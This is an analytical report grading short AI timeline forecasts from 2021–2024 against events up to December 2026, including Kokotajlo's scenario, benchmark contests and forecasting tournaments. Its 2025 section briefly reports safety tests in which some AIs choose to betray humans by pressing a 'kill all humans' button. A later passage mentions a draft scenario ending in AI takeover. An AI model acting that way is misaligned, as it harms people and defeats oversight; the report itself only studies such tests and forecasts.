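# How short AI timeline forecasts made in 2021–2024 fared by 2026

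## What a timeline forecast says and how it can be scored

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when a specified AI capability will exist, ideally with a probability for each possible date. Between 2021 and 2024, many researchers, forecasters and company leaders made such forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, and a good number thought it might be only years away. The forecasts varied widely in form. One researcher wrote a year-by-year story running up to 2026. Panels predicted scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. Academics answered surveys, users of the forecasting website Metaculus kept a running estimate of the date, heads of AI companies publicly named years, and a few analysts extrapolated trends in computing power to estimate when AI might do AI research on its own. By December 2026,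 the dates for many of these predictions had arrived.

The dates mattered to people working on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, because they affected which work was worth doing. Someone who expects AGI in thirty years can fund a slow research programme and train students for it, while someone who expects it in four has to rely on existing methods and on laws that a legislature could pass quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect AI that can replace a company's researchers to arrive in 2027. Much of their argument for a pause or a substantial slowdown depends on their judgement that companies are not on track to make such a system safe, but they call it "incredibly urgent" because they expect the system so soon.

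In the governance turn after 2022, much safety effort shifted from technical alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) toward policy, regulation and public advocacy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted 45 organisations with the equivalent of 489 full-time staff working on non-technical AI safety. Their growth sped up around 2023, but a straight line from 2010 to 2025 also fits the data well, so headcount alone is weak evidence of a sudden break. More than 300 researchers used the AI governance tag on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022. Technical work kept its appeal. The people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were most excited about governance research and two technical areas, black-box evaluations (tests of a model's outward behaviour) and mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside it).

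### What counts as arrival

A timeline forecast has to specify the event it predicts, and AGI is hard to define. AI academics in a 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Answers also changed a great deal depending on whether respondents had to give the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matches a given probability.

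As of December 2026, AI is doing things that few people would have called narrow in 2021. In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old mathematical problem. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out, however, that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. There is no agreed AGI milestone, so nobody has declared one met.

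When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra qualified, Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted from the press briefing in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and said AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes, and no generally accepted empirical test exists. Musser (2026) writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AI reached AGI several years ago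 by some older definitions, while by others it still lacks essential faculties. The verdict that AGI has not arrived is therefore fair under a demanding definition but disputable under a loose one, so a forecast date for AGI is close to useless without the definition behind it.

Some forecasters now use milestones that are easier to define. Under the AI Futures Project's definitions, an Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Both definitions depend on what a company would choose in a hypothetical situation, so judging whether either milestone has been reached will still require some argument.

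Progress toward such milestones has its own vocabulary:

- A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that it completes with a stated success rate (50% or 80%). The doubling time is how long that length, or any other growing quantity, takes to double.
- Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. A tenfold better algorithm counts the same as ten times as much hardware, and either adds one order of magnitude, a factor of ten.
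- Labour uplift is how many times faster AI makes a researcher's or engineer's own work. AI research acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities advance than they did before AI contributed much to the research.

Uplift in staff productivity is always larger than the resulting acceleration of the project. If a project spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments to run, a tool that doubles coding speed cuts the total time by a quarter, and the project moves 1.33 times as fast. A claim of 1.7-fold acceleration is therefore much stronger than a claim that staff are 1.7 times as productive.

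### Median, mode and the other forms

The most complete forecast is a probability distribution over dates, but most people quote only one number from it. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the mode is the single most likely year. AGI forecasts are heavily skewed, because the event cannot happen in the past but might take a very long time, so their median and mode differ.

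Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder is heavily skewed toward later dates. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. That puts 40% of the probability in the five years before the median, or about 8% a year, and another 40% in the following fifty-plus years, at well under 1% a year. In a forecast like this, the most likely single year can fall well before the median, so a forecaster can truthfully name that year while thinking that the event will probably come later.

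Some journalists have confused the most likely year with the median. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI research automating itself during 2027. By publication, the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved to 2028. The scenario kept 2027 because that was still his most likely year and because the date "would be annoying to change", according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by one of the co-authors. Several newspapers later reported a delay after comparing 2027 with the output of a new model run with median inputs. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists this error and another, that some papers mistook Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had slipped from 2028 to the end of 2030, and counting from 2027 makes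 that delay look a year longer.

A scenario can also run too fast even when its writer is right about every stage, because writers usually build the story by repeatedly choosing what is most likely to happen next. Suppose reaching AGI takes three successive, independent stages, and the length of each follows a gamma distribution (a standard lopsided curve) with shape 2 and a scale of one year. Each stage most likely takes one year but takes two on average. A scenario built stage by stage reaches AGI in three years, but the total most likely takes five, with a median of about 5.7.

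A trendline gives the growth rate of some quantity, but the reader must decide what level of it amounts to AGI. Named dates are the hardest kind of forecast to interpret. "AGI by 2027" from a company head might be a median, a mode or the earliest date the speaker takes seriously, and it is often unclear from the remark which is meant.

Some forecasts are also conditional. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for a government slowdown, and that some of its authors had assumed there would be none. Its forecasts are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow development, a late arrival will not count against such a forecast.

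### Scoring what has resolved

There are two standard ways to score a forecast on a yes-or-no question once the answer is known. Both use *p*, the probability the forecaster gave to the event, and *o*, the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Log score = ln(*p*) if the event happened, ln(1 − *p*) if it did not

A perfect forecast gets a Brier score of 0 and a log score of 0. Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Log scores are otherwise negative, and closer to zero is better. Under either rule, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Raising a forecast from 90% to 99% for something that fails to happen worsens the Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the log penalty, from −2.3 to −4.6.

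Averaged over many questions, these scores partly reflect calibration. Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that of fifty events given a 20% chance, about ten occur. Calibration cannot be judged from a single question, such as when AGI will arrive. Superforecasters are people with top records in forecasting tournaments. They earned those records mostly on geopolitical questions, so showing that their calibration carries over to AI requires separate evidence.

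A scenario has to be split into separate predictions and graded one by one, and the grader's choices can change the score considerably. The public record of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, covers 69 predictions, of which 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. The score is 48% counting only the predictions that came fully true, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. Easy predictions also inflate the score. When the AI Futures Project reviewed *AI 2027*, it noted that one long passage about how companies train their models was already true when the scenario was published.

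A trend forecast can be scored by dividing the actual pace by the predicted pace. If a quantity is forecast to double every six months but doubles every eight, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. The same ratio can be calculated for a single threshold. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was valued at that amount in October, six months after publication, so the ratio is 2/6, or about a third.

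Combining such ratios takes judgement. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at 58–66% of the scenario's pace, averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over single predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power. By August 2026 the group's figure was 70–90%, but it had dropped some of the older predictions, so the two ranges are not strictly comparable.

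A pace can also be used to calculate a new date. If a forecast puts an event *t* years after its starting point and the pace stays at *r*, the event comes after *t*/*r* years. At a pace of 65%, the events *AI 2027* describes for 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The weak point is the assumption that *r* stays constant. The group expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly later. Correcting for this, it got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

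### What a non-event can tell

Most AGI forecasts have not resolved at all. What can be scored is the probability that the forecaster gave to "not yet".

Two people might agree on a demanding definition of AGI but give it different chances of arriving by December 2026, such as 20% and 3%. AGI that meets their definition has not arrived.

| | Forecaster who said 20% | Forecaster who said 3% |
|---|---|---|
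| Probability given to "not yet" | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.0009 |
| Log score | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Log score if AGI had arrived | −1.61 | −3.51 |

The second forecaster scores better, but the gap is only weak evidence of better forecasting. The first gave non-arrival a probability of 0.80 and the second gave it 0.97, so the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.97, or about 0.82. An observer who began by trusting the two equally should now favour the second by 55 to 45. Reaching odds of ten to one would take about twelve independent non-events of this sort. An arrival would have been much stronger evidence, favouring the first forecaster by nearly seven to one (0.20/0.03).

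The evidence against bolder forecasts is stronger. Someone who gave AGI an 80% chance by the same date gave only a 20% chance to the actual outcome, no AGI, while the 3% forecaster gave it 97%. The likelihood ratio is about 0.21, or nearly five to one against the bolder forecast. How much an uneventful 2026 counts against "short timelines" therefore depends on how much probability the forecaster put on AGI before 2027, which can't be determined from a median alone.

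Medians also move later as time passes, even if the forecaster made no mistake. Once December 2026 has passed without the event, the forecaster who gave it a 20% chance of happening by then must spread all the probability over later dates. With no other news, the new median is the date that used to be the 60th percentile (0.20 plus half of 0.80). The AI Futures Project told a reader that evidence of slower progress can even leave a forecaster less certain than before, because it spreads the probability over more years in the long right tail.

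### Why intermediate predictions say more

Predictions about intermediate steps toward AGI resolve sooner than predictions of AGI itself, and there are many more of them. Suppose a fast-timeline forecaster gave 70% to AI passing some benchmark threshold by 2025 and a slow-timeline forecaster gave 20%. If AI passes it, the result favours the fast-timeline forecaster by 3.5 to 1. Five independent results like that would give a combined ratio of more than 500 to 1. Real items are never independent, because fast AI progress in one year raises scores on all of them, so the true ratio would be far smaller. Even so, a single such result is stronger evidence than the non-event described above.

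An unexpected result can be even more informative. In August 2026 the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model forecasts gave a probability of less than 4% that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. In November the group derived a factor of 1.7 for Anthropic from an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. This observation, if sound, would favour a rival model that had given it a 40% probability by at least ten to one. METR estimated the total speed-up at Anthropic to be about twofold, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

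A good record on intermediate predictions, such as benchmark scores, supports a forecaster's AGI date only as far as that date rests on them. In a survey of 421 people at the start of 2025, respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts for the year than those who expected this later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later found that the two groups had been about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can also agree about next year's benchmark scores and still be decades apart on AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean for real work. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades, as an example.

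## The 2021 scenario "What 2026 Looks Like", checked year by year

On 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* on the forum LessWrong. The story describes AI progress in each year from 2022 to 2026, so readers can now check almost all of it. Some people cite its accuracy as a reason to take his later scenario, *AI 2027*, seriously.

The post grew out of an online workshop that Kokotajlo organised with Katja Grace in June 2021. Participants wrote "vignettes", or plausible histories of the future, criticised the implausible parts of one another's and revised them, according to the announcement from AI Impacts (2021), a research group. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each following year as if the earlier ones had happened. He meant to continue until the story reached a singularity (runaway technological change), extinction or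 utopia, but published only the years to 2026. He admitted making up many details and expected the real world to diverge quickly from them. He wrote that anyone who later held this against him should produce their own vignette from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

He reposted it the next day as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. The word "median" was slightly inaccurate, because a story built by choosing the most plausible next step each time tends to place events earlier than its author's median forecast, as in the three-stage example above. Even so, the technical predictions turned out to be, if anything, slightly slow.

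### 2022 and 2023

In the story, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 is obsolete by 2022. The big AI companies have models trained on images and video as well as text, and have tuned some of them into chatbots that are fun but erratic and that intellectuals consider shallow. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and much of the early reaction fits that description. But Kokotajlo later acknowledged in the comments that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were.

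For 2023, Kokotajlo predicted "insane" hype, venture money pouring into start-ups whose products mostly didn't work yet, and training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He also predicted that revenue would be high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so. By the end of 2023, OpenAI was taking in more than $2 billion a year and training costs had passed $100 million, according to Collier's (2026) interview with Kokotajlo in Asterisk magazine, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Few people were predicting that in 2021. His revenue prediction is narrower than a prediction of profit, because the cost of a training run leaves out staff, failed experiments and the computing power that serves users.

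### 2024

In the scenario's 2024, the United States and China are in "a full-on chip battle" with export controls and tariffs. The American controls came sooner. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Astral Codex Ten and Collier both treat this as the right event in the wrong year. Read literally, Kokotajlo's entry says only that the battle would be under way in 2024, and it was. That May, the US government announced a 50% tariff on Chinese semiconductors for 2025, in a notice carried by Justia (2024). But his entries for 2022 and 2023 don't mention controls, so it seems fairer to say that he placed them two years too late.

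Kokotajlo wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 because the industry would have had time to build "lots of new fabs" (chip factories). Only seven opened between 2022 and 2024, and none could make the most advanced chips. Collier adds that many more were planned or under construction but nearly all were delayed, and that the shortage got worse, especially for the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. Kokotajlo agrees that he overestimated how fast companies could build fabs and how much AI would help design chips.

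Collier suggested that people with short timelines generally overestimate how fast the physical world changes. Kokotajlo disagreed, noting that he had predicted neither a wave of robots nor self-driving cars any time soon, and that he thinks he slightly underestimated how far AI would spread. As Collier replied, how many people use a chatbot is a separate question from how fast factories can be built. One wrong forecast about fabs doesn't establish a general bias, but fabs are the only large construction effort in the scenario.

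Kokotajlo also predicted that companies would train no substantially bigger models in 2024 and would spend their money refining the ones they had. Companies did pay more attention to efficiency, but they also trained some larger models, and he accepts that he was wrong about this. His figure for the largest training run, about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, was much closer. xAI trained its model Grok-2 that year with about 3 × 10²⁵.

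### The propaganda forecast

AI propaganda takes up much of the story from 2024 onward. Russia and others use language models to run cheap influence campaigns on social media. Political campaigns use models trained to shift people's opinions, with random polling as the measure of success, and chatbots nudge their users toward approved views. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, dominated by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, each with its own censorship. Mormons create a "Christian Coalition" version of the internet with its own email, social network and payment processor. (Kokotajlo also assumed in passing that Kamala Harris would win the 2024 presidential election, which Harris lost.)

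The separate internets that the scenario predicted never appeared. Elon Musk bought Twitter and moved it to the right, but many left-wing users stayed. Truth Social, Gab and Bluesky give some groups a space of their own, though Kokotajlo concedes that AI did not drive their creation. His main explanation for the miss is that many technology companies openly leaned left in 2021 and moderated content accordingly, and he expected that trend to continue and provoke a backlash. Instead the practice became unfashionable, and some of the companies sided with Donald Trump.

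Collier also offers a technical explanation. Models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give similar answers on many controversial questions, apparently because they learn from similar texts, and xAI has had only limited success in making its chatbot Grok differ. Kokotajlo adds that to train a persuasive model, a company would have to measure whether its users' opinions had shifted, which is hard.

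He told Collier that he was "probably just wrong about this overall", but he remains unsure how large the effect of AI propaganda is. The people who run bot farms know how well the bots work and don't publish the results, so the effect might be as big as he predicted. That doubt is reasonable for covert persuasion, but it doesn't support the rest of the forecast, because everyone would notice if the internet had split into separate ideological ones.

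### 2025

The forecast of AI agents is the best part of the post. Kokotajlo used the word "bureaucracies" for systems in which several copies or calls of a model divide up a task, and he says he came up with the idea by asking what the obvious next step would be. A company with a model that predicts text well can fine-tune it to generate text, which makes it a chatbot. The company can then train the chatbot to write notes to itself while working out an answer, a technique now called chain of thought. After that, several such models can call one another and check one another's output.

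In the story, these notes to self often turn into gibberish in 2024. In 2025, making models bigger is no longer "cool", and researchers concentrate on making them run longer before they answer. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024, and the field followed this approach in 2025. Frameworks in which one agent delegates work to others also followed. Kokotajlo thinks the sequence could be deduced from the technology of 2021, but that he was lucky with the exact years.

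Kokotajlo was wrong about how companies would build capable agents. In his scenario, AI learns by 2025 to play Diplomacy, a board game that requires negotiation, as well as human experts. Developers then train the same kind of system on more and more games until it becomes a capable agent. Cicero, an AI that played Diplomacy well, arrived in 2022, three years early. As Kokotajlo remembers it, Cicero matched humans only when they didn't know they were playing an AI, since people who knew could have tricked it into giving up its resources. Agents did come from combining language models with reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. Kokotajlo also expected a million players to flock to a Diplomacy website, which didn't happen.

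However, the scenario's account of safety research in 2025 looks familiar. In it, researchers set up situations in which an AI could gain by betraying humans. Some AIs press a "kill all humans" button and others refuse. Since researchers can also get an AI to explain that Islam is true, people can use the results to support almost any conclusion, and few are shocked. Collier says that the real 2025 brought plenty of such experiments and plenty of argument over what they meant. Kokotajlo briefly tried the Islam test on ChatGPT and, after a lot of coaxing, mostly got it to endorse Islam. The scenario's 2025 also includes a popular LessWrong post that turns out to have been written mostly by an AI, but neither of them could recall that happening.

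### 2026

Kokotajlo wrote of 2026 that "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned," and both he and Collier consider this prediction clearly correct. In the scenario, assistants do serious economic work, start-ups multiply and the stock market is "going crazy" about AI, all of which has happened. He also expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly, but the number is now above a billion.

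Kokotajlo's 2026 assistants are also companions that play video games with their users. He now says he should have done the arithmetic. To follow a game in real time, a model needs an enormous number of visual tokens, the units in which it processes images, and a company would earn little from offering the service.

In the 2026 of the story there is a new chip shortage. There is indeed a shortage, but the old one never ended.

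Kokotajlo also wrote that AI would not yet have accelerated world GDP growth. This cannot be settled yet, because the full figures for 2026 will not be available until next year. The claim is about world growth, so a data-centre construction boom that raises output in one country would not refute it.

In the post's section on what Kokotajlo called "chatbot class consciousness", people ask chatbots about their feelings and desires millions of times a day. Companies first want consistent answers, but users find flat denials boring, so the chatbots end up describing what pains and pleases them, complaining that the system is rigged and wishing for world peace. In reality, companies did begin with flat denials, such as "as a language model, I don't have feelings", and some later moved away from them. Anthropic wrote a constitution describing the character it wants Claude to have, and the company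 avoids making Claude deny having feelings in case the denial is false. OpenAI still presents its chatbot more as a tool.

The predicted complaints about injustice did not become the norm. Kokotajlo calls this part half right and thinks he gave market forces too much weight. Collier doubts that they mattered much, because Anthropic's and xAI's choices look ideological to her and the companies mostly serve different customers.

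### The grades

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (Jonny Spicer, 2025) graded the scenario's predictions for 2022 to 2024. Spicer included every statement that could count as a meaningful prediction, even vague ones such as "the hype is building", and scored each as wrong (0), ambiguous or a near miss (1), or right (2). Spicer also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (no trend pointed to it). The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick search. Spicer changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, who did not check every item or endorse every score.

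| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| Sum | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

The totals here are sums of the yearly rows. Spicer's total row lists 8 partial and 6 wrong, which would make only 33 in all. Spicer reports an average correctness of 1.43 out of 2, while the rows give 1.34. Neither error changes the overall result much. Accuracy fell each year, as one would expect in a scenario where each year builds on the one before. Spicer's impression was that the technical claims did better than the social ones and that Kokotajlo had been too pessimistic about what AI would be able to do.

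For comparison, Spicer cites an earlier study of futurists by the research group Arb, in which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 on the same scale. Asimov's predictions were for 36 years ahead on average, while Kokotajlo's were for one to three years ahead, so the gap in their scores is weak evidence of which of them was the better forecaster.

Another grader could easily have reached different totals. Spicer lists the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive hits, but Collier and Kokotajlo count it as a miss. Kokotajlo's own numbers don't resolve the disagreement, since he put the biggest models at half a trillion parameters in 2023, nothing much bigger in 2024, and "trillions" by 2025. Spicer also ranked the prediction of fading hype and slowing chatbot growth in 2024 among the worst, but one reader replied that it had been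 "completely on the money". A forecaster at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, raised the same problem with *AI 2027*, complaining that nobody can measure how many details of a story were right or how close they came.

Spicer stopped grading at 2024, so the grades below for 2025 and 2026 are original to this report. They apply Spicer's three categories to fifteen claims from the 2021 text, and no second grader has checked them.

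| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Running models for longer replaces size as the main focus; treachery tests give confusing results; AIs offer few helpful new ideas about alignment | Expert-level Diplomacy | Games as the training route to agents; a million new Diplomacy players; a popular LessWrong post mostly by an AI |
| 2026 | Assistants do serious economic work; start-ups and AI stocks boom; hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users | A new chip shortage; chatbots' account of themselves | Companions that play video games; rapidly strengthening propaganda; separate ideological internets |

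Across the two years, 6 claims were right, 3 partly right and 6 wrong. The share that was fully right was 43% for 2025 and 38% for 2026. The table leaves out GDP, which is still unresolved, and a claim that training a given model would cost a hundredth as much in 2025 as in 2020, which depends on disputed estimates of algorithmic progress. The percentages are sensitive to how claims are counted, because three of the misses come from one mistaken idea about games and two from another about propaganda. If each idea counted only once, half of the claims for the two years would be fully right.

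### Whether the record carries over to his later forecasts

Collier told Kokotajlo that rereading the post had made *AI 2027* more frightening and asked how much the earlier success should count in favour of the later scenario. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he replied.

Selection after the fact is one reason for caution. People still discuss this scenario in 2026 because so much of it came true, while nobody interviews the people who wrote the ones that failed. If twenty people each wrote a scenario with a 5% chance of matching events this well by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. Several people did write vignettes at the time. The collection in AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) had no systematic method for selecting scenarios without bias. In one vignette, which a reader posted under the workshop announcement, AI-generated ideologies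 take over universities, small civil wars break out and society forgets how to do serious science.

Failed forecasts of fast progress are also easy to find. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts for that year, includes one from a social media user who expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score listed was 37.2%.

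The selection problem is real but limited here. Kokotajlo's post attracted attention before most of it could come true. Two newsletters linked to it within a month, and OpenAI hired him about a year after he wrote it. Scenarios with this much dated detail were also rare, so there were few chances for one to come true by luck. And he made dozens of predictions, many about different things, so luck is a weaker explanation than it would be for a single bold prediction.

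*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) presents a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional economic forecasters, which all support the view that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a signal predict them often and are occasionally right. This applies much better to a forecast of imminent AGI than to the 2021 scenario, much of which was cautious, predicting no measurable effect on GDP, no self-driving cars and agents that get distracted. Kokotajlo praises Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who in the 2000s already expected AGI in the late 2020s. If AGI does arrive then, Legg's success alone would not show that his method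 was sound.

Most informed readers in 2021 expected far less than Kokotajlo did. According to Astral Codex Ten, it took real effort at the time to get an AI to add single-digit numbers correctly more than half the time, and almost nobody outside research had ever talked to one. In an online exchange with Kokotajlo, Thane (2025) called the post "surprisingly prescient", citing the arrival of reasoning models, AIs' trouble producing new ideas and the relative lull of 2024, and admitted having been unable to predict any of it back then. The record is therefore strong evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were heading better than most educated people did.

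The scenario's accuracy is weaker evidence that Kokotajlo could forecast better than people he knew. He told Thane that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic had read the post in 2021 and found it "about right". Thane asked whether his advantage had been unusual skill or just paying attention to the right subject when few others were. Kokotajlo answered that the best way he knows to make unusually good predictions is to pay attention to the right things early and then extrapolate simply. But far more people follow AI closely now, so this approach should give him less of an advantage.

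Kokotajlo never published the part of his forecast that matters most for AGI timing, an unfinished draft of the 2027 chapter that ended with AI taking over. When he wrote the post, his median for AGI was around 2029, and he expected a singularity between 2027 and 2029. He disclosed this later because he had noticed that many readers agreed with the story while expecting AGI to take twenty years or more. He thought they had missed what its events implied.

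He may be right about that, but it limits what the record can prove. As with the benchmark forecasts discussed earlier, people who expected AGI early and people who expected it late could agree about the published years, so the accuracy of those years hardly supports one view over the other. It does count against anyone who thought in 2021 that language models would never become useful agents. The takeover and the singularity would distinguish the two views, but they fall outside the five years that anyone can grade.

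Kokotajlo also regards his later scenario as the harder forecast. For the 2021 post, he had to predict three transitions, from models that predict text to models that generate it, then to chain of thought, then to agents. *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more transitions, including very large teams of agents, models that keep learning while in use, entirely new architectures and AI research that speeds itself up. He told Thane that this made it feel more speculative than the 2021 post had. His errors so far have gone in opposite directions, so they don't show which way to correct his next forecast. In 2021 he underestimated AI on the whole, while progress has so far been slower than *AI 2027* predicted, according to the AI Futures Project's own grading.

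## Benchmark contests, forecasting panels and expert surveys, 2021–2024

In August 2021, the month Kokotajlo published his scenario, professional forecasters began predicting benchmark scores for money. Over the next three years, superforecasters and several thousand AI researchers also gave numbers or dates for AI progress. Most people in these groups expected slower progress than Kokotajlo did, so their forecasts show how a more cautious observer would have fared.

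### The 2021 benchmark contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned the benchmark forecasts and reviewed the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). Forecasters on a platform called Hypermind predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years. MATH, which Steinhardt's own group had released, contains mathematics contest problems. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to postgraduate level. The third benchmark tested whether AI could recognise actions in short videos, and the fourth tested whether image classifiers could cope with pictures altered to fool them.

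In August 2021 the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. On 30 June 2022, the date of the first forecasts, Google released results for Minerva, a language model trained on extra mathematical text. It scored 50.3%, almost reaching the 2025 forecast three years early.

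Minerva's release just before the deadline was a coincidence. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, where they expected 57.1% and the best model scored about 68%. They had considered both this result and Minerva's very unlikely. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, while resistance to altered images improved more slowly.

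Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may have made them look worse than they were. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit explained why the MMLU result fell outside Lifland's 90% interval, but was 90% sure that the MATH result of 50.3% would have been above the 95th percentile of Lifland's forecast even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who used software without the limit. Minerva's MATH score was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

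AI researchers would probably have done no better. Steinhardt had expected less progress on MATH than the forecasters did, and he believed most of his colleagues expected even less. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were far beyond what AI could do.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for 2023. He and his research group spent an hour listing possible improvements to Minerva and estimating how much each might add, as he describes in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). His medians were close to those of the Metaculus community.

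| Forecast | Hypermind | Metaculus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | – | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | – | 67.5% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% | 74% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 83% | 86.4% |

The first two forecasts date from 2021 and the other two from July 2022. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 did well, with the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) he ranked Metaculus and himself roughly level, and Hypermind last. The ranking covers only two questions, so it is weak evidence of who forecasts better in general. It does suggest that the misses of 2021 were avoidable, because an hour of thinking about where the next gains would come from was enough to produce a reasonable forecast one year ahead.

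Even the better forecasters found it harder to predict three years ahead. In July 2022, the Metaculus median forecast for accuracy on MATH in June 2025 was 88%. By June 2025, the best models were scoring above 97% on a 500-problem sample of the benchmark.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Participants worked in teams and earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The tournament had 172 questions, and the answers to 38 were known by mid-2025.

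In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review from September 2025, the institute reports the probability that each group had given to what actually happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. (QuALITY tests whether a model understands long texts.)

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
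| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI wins olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every item. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, though the results are far from independent.

Some of the superforecasters' error came from news they had missed. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th-percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%, according to Steinhardt, who thinks they failed to anticipate Minerva. The AI experts may simply have heard about Minerva in time. By the final stage, the experts' median forecast for 2024 had reached 80%, close to Steinhardt's 80.7%.

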